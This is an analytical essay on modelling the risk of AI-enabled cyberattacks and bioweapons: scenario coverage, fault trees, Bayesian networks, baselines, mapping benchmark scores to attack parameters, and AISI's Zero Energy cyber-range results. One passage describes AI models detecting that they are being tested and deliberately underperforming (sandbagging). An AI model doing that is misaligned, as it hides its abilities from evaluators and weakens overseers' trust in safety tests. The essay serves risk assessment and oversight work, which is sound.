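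How much this matters depends on what share of the risk the team has modelled. If the $200 million figure for the nine attacks is correct, the full total is $200 million divided by that share.

| Share of the risk that the nine attacks cover | Damage from everything else | Full total | Against a $1 billion limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $50 million | $250 million | Well under |
| 20% | $800 million | $1 billion | At the limit |
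| 5% | $3.8 billion | $4 billion | Four times over |

If the team thinks the three shares are equally likely, the expected damage is the average of the three totals, $1.75 billion. Dividing $200 million by the average share, 35%, gives only $571 million, so a team that used the average share would wrongly conclude that the expected damage was within the limit.

Rankings of safeguards are more robust, but they can change too. Suppose the nine attacks cause $200 million of damage. One safeguard prevents $100 million of that and does nothing elsewhere. Another prevents $60 million of it, plus a tenth of the damage from all other scenarios. If the nine attacks make up 80% of the total risk, the first safeguard is better because it prevents $100 million of damage and the second prevents $65 million. If they make up only 20%, the second is better because it prevents $140 million. A low estimate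 can therefore be used to rank safeguards only if they would compare in roughly the same way in the missing scenarios.

Murray and colleagues propose to enforce a general limit by scaling it down to the scenarios they have modelled. If the nine modelled attacks accounted for 20% of the total damage, the $1 billion limit would become $200 million for those attacks. But their actual share is unknown. For ordinary cybercrime, an analyst could roughly estimate it by comparing the modelled baseline with outside estimates of total damage, which run to hundreds of billions of dollars. That would give the attacks' share of past damage, which may be very different from their share of the damage that AI adds.

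The difference would be largest if AI made new kinds of attack possible, but a rule that favours common attacks tends to exclude those. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this bias in the methodology paper and mention the possibility of an AI agent attacking self-driving vehicles with AI-driven worms (programs that spread by themselves). They argue that the bias may be justified over 12 months because new scenarios are probably a fairly small part of the risk. That is plausible for the number of attacks but less so for the damage, since a single very large attack can do more harm than thousands of ordinary ones.

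New attacks are also hard to fit into a model built on baselines. The cyber paper gives the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium plant, which presumably never happens today. The baseline number of attackers is then zero, and any multiple of zero is still zero, so the modeller has to estimate the number of future attackers from scratch. Murray and colleagues say that threats nobody has yet imagined need a different approach.

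*Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes that standing teams keep inventing detailed catastrophes, such as a car bomb in Atlanta containing radioactive caesium, and that insurance analysts estimate the probability and cost of each. The teams would use the results to guide the next round of invention. The paper argues that estimates based only on observed events are systematically biased, which is hard to dispute for events with no precedent. Repeated rounds should reduce the unmodelled risk, but analysts would still not know how much of it remained.

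There is no agreed test for when a set of scenarios is large enough. Jackson and colleagues find no objective criteria even for cybersecurity, where good catalogues of attacks exist, and they list ways to measure coverage among their research priorities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies' published safety plans partly on whether they justify the claim that the company has made an adequate effort to map all possible risk pathways. Wisakanto and colleagues let the assessor decide when to stop, but require the assessor to record the reasons. Both approaches are useful checks on diligence, but a diligent team can still miss scenarios, as Rasmussen's did with the sequence of events at Three Mile Island.

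Wisakanto and colleagues also avoid adding up the scenarios, because their categories deliberately overlap and a sum could count some harms twice. Their headline figure is the highest risk level that any scenario reaches. This highlights the worst danger, but a system with forty severe scenarios gets the same headline figure as a system with one. Readers need the accompanying count of scenarios to tell them apart.

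Two teams could partly check coverage by drawing up lists of scenarios separately. If each team found 20 scenarios and 18 were the same, that would be mildly reassuring. If only four were the same, that would be a clear sign that many more were missing from both lists. Even a large overlap could mislead, because teams with similar training who use the same catalogues are likely to miss the same scenarios.

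## Choosing the structure of the model

After picking a scenario, a team must decide which steps the attack needs and how they fit together. These choices determine how the team combines its estimates, so two teams with the same evidence can reach different totals.

### Fault trees and event trees

The fault trees and event trees that Rasmussen's team drew for reactors also work for attacks. In a fault tree, the events that could lead to a harm, such as a hospital losing its records, meet at junctions called gates. An AND gate requires all of its input events to happen, while an OR gate requires only one. The analyst can use the finished tree to find the smallest combinations of events that lead to the harm. Touzet and colleagues suggest estimating and guarding against those combinations first.

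One event tree from Touzet and colleagues starts when a developer releases a model that can devise very convincing phishing schemes, which trick people into revealing passwords or opening malicious files. The tree then branches on whether criminals adapt the model for attacks, whether existing defences catch the attacks, and whether the attackers get into critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to a widespread power failure. Engineers sometimes combine an event tree with a fault tree in a bow-tie diagram, which has a central event in the middle, the fault tree of its causes on the left and the event tree of its consequences on the right.

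Two formulas cover most of the arithmetic. If an attack needs *n* steps, and pᵢ is the chance that step *i* succeeds once the earlier steps have succeeded, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product:

P(attack succeeds) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If attackers have *m* alternative routes through a single step, and route *j* works with chance qⱼ, the chance that at least one works is one minus the chance that they all fail:

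P(step succeeds) = 1 − (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − qₘ)

Suppose a gang can get into a company's systems by phishing an employee, which works 20% of the time, or by exploiting a software flaw, which works 37.5% of the time. If the gang tries both, both fail 50% of the time (0.8 × 0.625), so it gets in the other 50%. This assumes that the routes fail independently, which is doubtful when the same security team guards both. Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps doesn't require that assumption, as long as each figure is the chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded.

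Sometimes attackers have to commit to one route because trying both would expose them. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues call this a CHOICE gate. A gang that had to choose, and picked the software flaw, would get in 37.5% of the time, instead of 50% if it could try both routes.

### The basic equation

SaferAI's models place the chain of steps inside a larger equation:

Damage per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

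Murray and colleagues estimate the number of actors and the number of attempts separately because AI can affect them differently. It can lead people who would not otherwise have tried crime to try it, and it can let existing criminals work faster.

The next table applies the equation to an invented case of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The 50% chance of breaking in comes from the two routes above. AI increases it to 60% by raising the success rate of phishing from 20% to 36%.

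| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 260 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance of breaking in | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Chance of gaining administrator rights | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Chance of spreading through the victim's systems | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of locking the files | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds (product of the four steps) | 12% | 16.8% |
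| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.1 million |
| Damage per year | $240 million | $721 million |

No single factor rises by more than half, but the damage triples because the increases multiply: 1.3 × 1.5 × 1.4 × 1.1 is about 3. An assessor who tested only whether AI helps with the four steps would find a 40% increase and miss most of the change. (Dividing the extra $481 million among the factors is harder, because the effect of each depends on the others.)

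Defenders can also use the equation to decide where to act. Halving any factor halves the damage, but a cut of ten percentage points reduces the damage more at a step where attackers are already less likely to succeed. Reducing the chance of spreading from 50% to 40% removes a fifth of the damage, while reducing the chance of locking the files from 80% to 70% removes only an eighth.

Choices about structure can matter as much as the estimates. If the model allowed the gangs only one way in, the damage without AI would be $180 million instead of $240 million. Adding a fifth step, "avoid detection", with a 70% chance of success, would reduce the $240 million to $168 million. The extra step would be right if none of the other estimates allowed for detection. But experts who said that gangs spread half the time were probably already counting the gangs that get caught, in which case the fifth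 step would count the same failures twice.

Murray and colleagues have rules to avoid this in the cyber paper. They take their steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' methods under 14 aims, such as getting into a system or stealing passwords. They leave out any aim whose failure would not stop the attack, and sometimes also evading defences, because the estimates for other steps already cover it. They break an aim into specific methods only where that makes estimation easier. For attacks by states they often keep to the broad aims, since outsiders rarely know which methods a state will use. In the workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues point out that no comparable catalogue exists for biological weapons or loss of control, so modellers in those fields have to devise their own steps.

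The resulting chains are simple. Each step either succeeds or fails, and the attack succeeds only if every step does. If someone cuts a gang off after it has stolen half the files, the attack therefore counts as a failure, even though the victim might still pay. Experts also give a single figure for a step that a gang repeats, such as moving from one machine to the next, although the step probably gets easier with practice.

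Murray and colleagues considered mapping a typical company's systems and every route an attacker could take through them. They rejected this much more detailed approach because one company cannot represent thousands of different ones, data on particular set-ups is scarce, and experts might never finish so many estimates.

### Bayesian networks

Trees are awkward to use when one condition affects several parts of an attack, or when the analyst wants to revise the estimates with new evidence. A Bayesian network can handle both. It is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it.

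In the ransomware case, suppose that 40% of companies have strong security monitoring, which affects only the spreading step. Gangs spread in 20% of these companies and 70% of the others. The average chance of spreading is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.5, the figure in the table. The analyst can now calculate that if 80% of companies had strong monitoring, the chance of spreading would fall to 30%, and the damage with AI would fall from $721 million to $432 million.

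The analyst can also reason backwards. If a gang has spread through a company's systems, the chance that the company had strong monitoring drops from 40% to 16%, because companies with strong monitoring account for only 0.08 of the 0.5 probability of spread. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends Bayesian networks partly for this reason. An investigator could start from an observed attack and trace its likely causes, and a new test result for an AI model would update the probabilities of every variable connected to it.

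The drawback is that the tables grow quickly. The spreading step needs two probabilities, one for each level of monitoring. If it also depended on three levels of attacker skill and four levels of AI capability, it would need 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. One more condition with three levels would raise that to 72. Experts would have to supply most of these figures, often for combinations nobody has seen.

Gates keep the probability tables in a Bayesian network small. With ten causes, each either present or absent, a full table needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations, but an OR gate needs only ten numbers, one per cause, if the causes act separately. Murray and colleagues therefore build tree-like pieces into their Bayesian networks.

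A standard Bayesian network cannot contain loops, and adding gates does not change this. For example, successful attacks bring in money, which attracts more gangs, which carry out more attacks. The arrows for these effects would lead back to where they started, so the modeller would have no order in which to calculate the probabilities.

### Two networks for cyber risk

SaferAI's models and Jackson and colleagues' threshold paper both use Bayesian networks, but they start from different questions. Each of SaferAI's models follows one kind of attack from start to finish and produces a figure in dollars. Jackson and colleagues wanted to show whether AI had crossed a risk threshold, so they started from a general statement of what would be intolerable. In their example, AI changes attackers' methods so much that cyber defence cannot keep up. They break this down into measurable variables, such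 as the volume of phishing and the quality of AI-written messages. The network's final variable could have states from "low" to "intolerable", and the result would be the probability of each.

The biggest practical difference is in how the models represent defences. SaferAI's models include them only implicitly, in the probability that each step succeeds, and hold them constant as AI improves. Jackson and colleagues model defences as separate variables, informed by measurements such as how long defenders take to contain an intrusion or how often an AI model refuses harmful requests.

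Phishing shows why a risk model should include defences as well as attacks. In a 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues, 54% of people clicked on links in emails from an automated AI system, compared with 12% for traditional phishing. A model of the attacker's side alone would show only this increase. But the same researchers also found that an AI model could detect 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms. If that detection rate held for the AI-written emails and every organisation used such a filter, only about 1.5% of the emails would get a click. If half of organisations used one, the figure would be about 28%. AI could therefore make phishing either more or less dangerous than before, depending on how many organisations adopt the defence.

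However, the phishing network is only an illustration. Its final variable is whether an employee opens a malicious email, which is several steps short of any harm. Jackson and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no standard way to turn test results into the probabilities in the network. SaferAI has filled in the probabilities in its models, but these models contain little more than the chance of each step given the one before, so an analyst cannot use success at one step to work out the chance of success at any other.

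Jackson and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks to Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random values for the uncertain parameters to produce a distribution of results. They object that simulation typically needs historical data. That objection seems too strict, because experts can supply ranges for the parameters instead, as Touzet and colleagues note. The two techniques can also be combined, as SaferAI does by using a Bayesian network to set out how the variables are connected and Monte Carlo simulation to calculate the result.

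A regulator enforcing a limit in dollars would find SaferAI's approach more useful, while one checking whether defences were keeping up would need an approach closer to the threshold paper's. Most experts at the workshop seemed to accept that the field will need several models. Jackson and colleagues explain that a model designed to be clear about a limit may poorly describe how safeguards reduce the risk, and that using one model for both purposes could distort the answers.

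### Detailed steps or a direct estimate

Breaking an attack into smaller steps makes each one easier for experts to judge and to match with a narrow test of an AI model. For example, an expert can more easily judge whether a gang could write a certain kind of malware than whether a whole attack would work. But Murray and colleagues describe two drawbacks in the methodology paper. Each time modellers split a step, they have to specify particular routes, and they miss others that an expert judging the whole step might have considered. Experts may also picture different attacks when they estimate different steps, so the combined figures may not describe any attack that could really happen.

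A more detailed model also requires more work from experts. SaferAI's model of ransomware against small businesses has ten factors that experts had to estimate at five levels of AI capability. In Murray and colleagues' study, each expert therefore gave 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then revised them in a second round. To save effort, the team did not ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI, since AI could add little to them.

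A more radical option is to drop the chain and ask experts to estimate the total harm. A critic of SaferAI's models argued for this in a public exchange with the team. Experts would look at everything known about an AI model, estimate the yearly damage and give their reasons. The critic's main complaint was that multiplying fixed factors leaves out the most important considerations. If attacks become very profitable, many more people will attempt them. But attackers will run out of easy targets, companies that are losing money will improve their defences, and governments may step in. Software makers may also use AI to find and fix flaws before criminals do. An expert estimating the total can weigh all these effects, unlike one estimating a single step.

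Such responses could be large. In the ransomware example, the profits could attract 50% more gangs the next year, or companies could react to their losses by raising the share with strong monitoring from 40% to 80%.

| Response in the second year | Damage with AI |
|---|---|
| None, as in the fixed model | $721 million |
| 50% more gangs | $1,081 million |
| More monitoring | $432 million |
| Both | $649 million |

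When both sides respond, the result happens to be close to the fixed model's, but that is an accident of the figures chosen.

SaferAI's team agreed that this was a weakness. Murray and colleagues had already noted in the methodology paper that a higher chance of success should attract more attackers, and that their models do not account for this. But the team was not convinced that experts would do better if asked for a total. In its workshops, experts had said that narrow questions were easier to reason about and had agreed more readily on the answers. The team also cited a textbook that lists studies from 1988 to 1996 in favour of breaking questions up, but granted that these were old and might not apply to AI. A total alone would also not show which steps caused the damage, so it would be of little use for choosing safeguards.

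The critic thought easy agreement was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree on every step but disagree on the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine, and the modeller has already decided that for them. The model then hides their uncertainty without reducing it. The team replied that experts may disagree on a total only because they have different scenarios in mind. That may be true, but when nobody knows which scenario is right, those differences are part of the uncertainty. The team conceded that it had no good answer to a version of this point.

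Neither side could cite a test that compared the two methods on AI risk. SaferAI hopes to use both and check the detailed estimates against the direct ones, but it has lacked the time to do so and the money to pay enough security experts. A fair test would randomly assign half of a group of experts to estimate the steps and the other half to estimate the total, then compare both results with a figure that will soon be known, such as next year's ransomware losses.

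For now, the critic has the better argument about totals, because the omitted responses could easily change the result by half. This assumes that experts consider those responses when they give a total, which is also untested. SaferAI has the better argument about choosing safeguards. Asking experts for the total as well would add one question to the 50, and a large gap between their total and the one calculated from the chain would suggest that the chain was missing something.

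### Letting the model change over time

Murray and colleagues chose a static model because they were looking only one year ahead and had little data. But attackers can learn a lot within a year. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, where attackers use what they learned from 100 failed attempts to design the 101st. If a gang attacks the same company ten times with a 12% chance each time, it has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once. If it learns enough to raise its chance by two percentage points after each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 91%. A static model can allow for this if experts give the average chance over all ten attempts, but they must then work out the effect of learning in their heads.

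Modellers can represent change over time explicitly by repeating the variables for each period. This also allows feedback without breaking the ban on loops, because this quarter's profits can point to next quarter's number of groups. The ransomware example has seven inputs: the number of groups, the attempts per group, the chance of success at each of four steps, and the damage per successful attack. Estimating all seven separately for each quarter of a year would take 28 numbers.

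Estimating the seven inputs once and adding rules for how they change takes less work. One rule might set how many new gangs appear for every extra $100 million of damage, and another how much companies improve their monitoring. If each rule needs a strength and a delay, the total is 11 numbers. The four new ones would be hard to estimate, though, because there is little data on how quickly criminals and companies respond to AI. In the workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues warn that adding such dynamics requires more parameters and makes the results substantially more uncertain.

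In an agent-based model, the analyst simulates many separate gangs and companies, each with its own rules for choosing targets or spending on security, and watches what happens as they interact. This could reveal patterns that nobody had thought to put in, such as gangs moving to smaller towns when city hospitals improve their defences. But the analyst has to write rules for every type of gang and company, and many different sets of rules could fit the same limited data.

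Murray and colleagues also considered Markov models, in which a system moves between states with fixed probabilities. These models show the timing of an attack clearly, but the number of states soon becomes unmanageable. A system with ten conditions, each true or false, can be in 1,024 states. Analysts have also rarely observed how often real systems move from one state to another.

The last option is to keep the model static and redo the estimates often. This adds no parameters, but it takes a lot of expert time. Participants at the workshop worried that risk modellers and the people who test AI models already lacked the resources to keep up. Re-estimation also corrects for a change only after it has happened.

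For a one-year estimate, it is probably most useful for the effort to add one rule for attackers and one for defenders, then run the model with high and low values for each. The analyst can then see which conclusions depend on those guesses. In the ransomware example, wider monitoring prevents 40% of the damage whether or not more gangs appear, so the case for monitoring does not depend on how criminals respond to profit. But a regulator with a damage limit of $1 billion would need to know how they respond, because the extra gangs alone would push the damage over that limit.

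## Gathering evidence on the baseline and on what AI adds

An analyst who has worked out the steps of an attack needs two values for most of them, one for a world without AI and one for a world in which attackers have it. Records of past attacks can supply some of the values for a world without AI. The analyst has to estimate the values with AI by combining evidence from tests of AI models, experiments with people and a small number of known crimes.

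### What past attacks can tell an analyst

To estimate the baselines for their nine cyber models, Murray and colleagues drew on government and police reports, security company figures, news coverage and case studies. This evidence can be very thin. One step in their model of ransomware against small businesses is getting malicious code to run on the victim's computers. The evidence for that step included the share of one security company's alerts that concerned suspicious scripts (6%) and the share of companies with advanced detection software (about half), neither of which is a success rate. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues put the success rate at 50%, with a range from 20% to 90%, and warned that the source material was weak.

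They could not calculate a success rate without a count of failed attacks. Criminals publish little, and mostly about attacks that worked. Companies often keep quiet about attacks to protect their reputations. Nobody can report an intrusion they haven't noticed, which probably matters most for espionage, where attackers try to stay hidden.

Undetected attacks make the baseline too low, but missing records of failed attacks are a bigger problem for estimating uplift. Suppose records show 100 successful attacks a year, each causing $1 million in damage. The baseline is $100 million a year whether attackers made 1,000 attempts or 10,000. But if experts judge that one attempt in five would succeed with AI, the estimated damage doubles to $200 million in the first case and rises twentyfold, to $2 billion, in the second.

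Estimates of the damage from a successful attack also vary widely, as Jackson and colleagues note, and Murray and colleagues attribute such differences partly to unstated assumptions. If a hospital pays a $1 million ransom, spends $2 million on rebuilding its systems and loses $6 million in income, one source could reasonably record $1 million and another $9 million. SaferAI faced a version of this problem when modelling criminals who steal and sell login details. The direct damage is the cost of removing the malware, but a buyer may use a stolen password for a ransomware attack. Murray and colleagues included a rough estimate of that later harm. An analyst who added the result to a separate ransomware model could count the same attack twice.

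Criminals also change their methods. The Clop gang used to lock victims' files as well as steal them, but now it increasingly just steals them, so an average cost from a few years ago may reflect a different kind of attack. Data more than a year old may be out of date, but the team often had to use it because there was nothing newer.

For biological weapons, the most useful evidence is the lack of attacks in recent years, which Murray and colleagues point out puts an upper limit on the risk. If there had been no major attack in 25 years, for example, a constant 12% chance of one each year would be hard to believe, because it would give only a 4% chance of going that long without one. But we could not tell from the record whether the chance was 10% a year or 0.001%. For an attack that would cost $10 billion, the average loss would be $1 billion a year at the higher chance and $100,000 at the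 lower. The limit also applies only to the conditions of those 25 years, which did not include today's AI.

### A test with three false estimates

Because the data are weak, SaferAI had a security expert review each baseline model. To test whether a reviewer would catch mistakes, Murray and colleagues put false values in place of three of the twelve probabilities in a model of ransomware attacks on small businesses, and rewrote the reasoning to match. They told the expert that the scenario might contain false values, but not how many or where.

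| Step | Team's estimate | False estimate | Expert's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting files to steal | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a significant obstacle |

The expert objected to all three, and the team concluded that the process works as planned, at least for cyber. That conclusion is generous, because the test involved only one person, who had been told to expect errors. The paper gives the expert's comments on the three false estimates but not on the nine genuine ones. If the expert objected to most of those as well, the test would show very little. The expert's mild reaction to the 85% figure may also reflect anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already seen. The team's cyber paper lists anchoring as a drawback of asking experts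 to review a finished model.

The test better supports reviewing each step separately. Together, the three false values would have lowered the attack's chance of success by only 39%, because two were too high and one was too low. A reviewer who saw only the total might have accepted it.

### Why a baseline without AI is disappearing

SaferAI defined its baseline as a world in which attackers have no AI, or only AI too weak to solve the team's easiest test task. To approximate this, Murray and colleagues relied mostly on data from the previous two or three years, before criminals had widely adopted AI. They noted that as late as May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only five of the 40 hacking puzzles in Cybench (12.5%). Because it could solve some of them, the attacks in the 2024 data may have involved some help from AI.

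Newer data will include much more criminal use of AI. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer cannot watch for criminals or cut them off. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which such models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months on a simulated network attack. Some are also very cheap to run. A long test run cost $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models.

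Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks carried out without AI to become increasingly hard to find, because attackers are starting to use AI in ways that outsiders cannot easily see. Analysts can keep using old figures, but these also reflect old defences. Alternatively, they can estimate what a new model adds to the AI that attackers already have. Suppose ransomware would cause $240 million of damage a year without AI, $500 million with the models now available and $721 million with a new one. The total uplift from AI is $481 million, of which the new model adds $221 million.

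The smaller figure is the right one for deciding whether to release that model, since the others would still be available if the regulator refused. But a regulator who looked only at such figures could approve ten models in a row that each raised the damage by 12%, which together would triple it. The old baseline is therefore worth keeping, even as a rough estimate.

### From a benchmark score to a parameter

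Evidence on uplift usually starts with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models. A benchmark score is a risk indicator, a measurable result from which an analyst infers a parameter. Benchmark scores are the evidence on uplift furthest from real harm, but they are cheap to collect, and testers can run the same tasks on every new model. SaferAI looked at two dozen cyber benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because they consisted of multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI model to mark the answers. It kept Cybench and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws that a model must find, exploit or repair.

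A score of 55% does not by itself say anything about a gang's chance of gaining administrator rights. Murray and colleagues connect the two in five steps:

1. They choose the benchmark whose tasks are most like the step in the attack.
2. They rank its tasks by difficulty. For Cybench, they use the time that the fastest human team needed. BountyBench has no reliable measure, so they had an AI model rank the tasks in several ways, combined the rankings and asked an expert to check part of the result.
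3. They pick about five tasks, from easy to hard.
4. For each task, they ask experts to imagine an AI model that can reliably solve everything up to that task but mostly fails at anything harder. "Reliably" means more than nine times in ten. The experts then estimate how likely the attacker would be to complete the step with full access to that model.
5. They join up the answers into a curve, from which anyone can read a value for a new AI model once it has taken the benchmark.

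With invented answers, the result might look like this.

| Hardest task the AI model can solve | Chance of gaining administrator rights |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 60% |
| Task 8 of 40 | 61% |
| Task 16 | 64% |
| Task 24 | 70% |
| Task 32 | 77% |
| Task 40 | 85% |

A new model that could solve everything up to task 28 would fall halfway between 70% and 77%, at 73.5%. If nothing else changed, the damage would rise by 22.5%. The same procedure works for the number of gangs or the cost of each attack, although the link between a hacking puzzle and a ransom payment is much weaker.

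Experts need to answer only once, because the curve then covers models that do not exist yet. But AI models don't solve tasks in a neat order. One might solve task 30 and fail task 12, so the analyst has to decide which row of the table describes it best. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench, and SaferAI had to treat it as if it could solve every task up to a particular one.

### How the mapping fails

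No benchmark that met SaferAI's conditions covered social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away access. SaferAI therefore had to use Cybench and BountyBench to inform every parameter in all nine risk models, including those for an amateur sending phishing emails. The team asked experts to infer an AI model's wider abilities from the tasks it could solve. This is reasonable if abilities rise together, which they do not always do. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compared that OpenAI model with an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol. The score for finding and exploiting software flaws rose from 85% to 100%, while the score for evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%. An analyst who used the first score to estimate the evasion step would have overestimated the improvement.

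Benchmarks can also become saturated, which means that a model solves every task. That model and any better one are then both at the top of the curve. In the invented table, both would get 85%, even if the better one really gave attackers a 95% chance, so the estimate is only a minimum.

In 2025, AI models still scored well below the maximum on the cyber benchmarks Cybench and BountyBench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, solved about 20% of Cybench. By October, the best scores SaferAI used were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. Those scores are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, another cyber benchmark, and much of Cybench is probably too easy for a model that strong. Saturation affects all nine of SaferAI's risk models, since they use only Cybench and BountyBench.

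Testers can replace the old tasks. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the technology company noze, the same model scored only 39% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model's training data may have included the older ones. Either way, testers can use the new version to distinguish between models again. But SaferAI's curve depends on the individual tasks, so the experts must give new estimates each time testers replace them.

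A third problem is that a model may detect that it is being tested. It might then refuse requests that it would otherwise accept, or perform below its ability (sandbagging). OpenAI's November 2026 system card (its published safety report) for GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, recorded more signs that the model had detected it was being tested. This does not show that the model sandbagged, but it is a reason to put less trust in a reassuring score.

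Even a small chance of hidden ability can dominate an estimate. Suppose an AI model's test score implies $300 million of damage a year, but there is a 10% chance that the test missed most of its ability and the true figure is $5 billion. The expected damage is then $770 million, more than twice what the score implies. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume accurate tests. They expect that the chance of testers failing to draw out a model's full ability would outweigh any other parameter if it were included, because it would affect every risk model at once.

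### Simulated networks

In an open-ended test, the AI model gets a goal and has to work out the steps itself. AISI builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, for these tests. One of them, "The Last Ones", involves a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

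That network was small and weakly defended, so AISI spent five months building a harder one, called Zero Energy. It represents a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research sections. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Nobody planted a way in, and the AI model started on an attacker's computer without any login details. It had to take control of the research section by recovering its administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

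AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that both models solved the cyber range in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12 and GPT-6 Astra 11 times out of 11, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Both models did original security research during the runs, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools.

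The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection but no security staff to respond to an alarm, and one important Windows defence was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking in from outside. However, AISI thinks the models can probably do more than they showed, and they might have done better with a bigger budget or a person guiding them.

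The results are useful for some parts of a ransomware model and almost useless for others.

| Parameter | What the Zero Energy results add |
|---|---|
| Criminal groups | Nothing direct |
| Attempts per group per year | A run is cheap enough that money would rarely be the limit |
| Chance of breaking in | Little, because the router error gave the models a head start |
| Chance of gaining administrator rights | Strong evidence where nobody is watching the network |
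| Chance of spreading through the systems | Also strong, with the same condition |
| Chance of locking the files | Nothing, since the goal was only to take control |
| Damage per success | Nothing |

Even for the two steps with strong evidence, the analyst should not enter 100%. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would still have a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. More importantly, all the runs were on one network, Zero Energy. They show that GPT-6.2 Astra can defeat that network consistently, but they are much weaker evidence of how many of the thousands of real company networks it could defeat. Most real company networks use cloud services, which Zero Energy does not have.

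Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But Haigh also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra evaded detection only about half the time supports his warning about security teams. For a small business with no such team, Zero Energy may be a fairly realistic test, or even a hard one.

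AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which is different from what a model can do alone. The uplift might be enormous for a hobbyist who could never have attacked such a network unaided, while a leading state's hackers might have got in anyway and would mainly save time.

### Trials of people with and without AI

Researchers measure uplift directly by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI and comparing the results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in biology relevant to weapons. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory to attempt five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic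 sequence. They received goals and safety training but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials.

Half the participants could use the internet but not AI. The other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The assessors did not know who was in which group. The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

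| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference in the first row is far too small to mean anything, and the difference in the second narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Other results also suggest that AI helped modestly. People with AI grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. They struggled most with DNA assembly, where the AI models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. During the trial, the people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

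An analyst should not enter this result as zero uplift. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6. That estimate is more informative, but they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

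The 1.4 figure is also easy to misuse in a chain of steps, where each step needs an estimate for people who completed the earlier ones. The 1.4 is not limited to those people. Applying it to each of the three core tasks would nearly triple the calculated chance of completing all three, but the same analysis put the actual increase at about 1.3 times.

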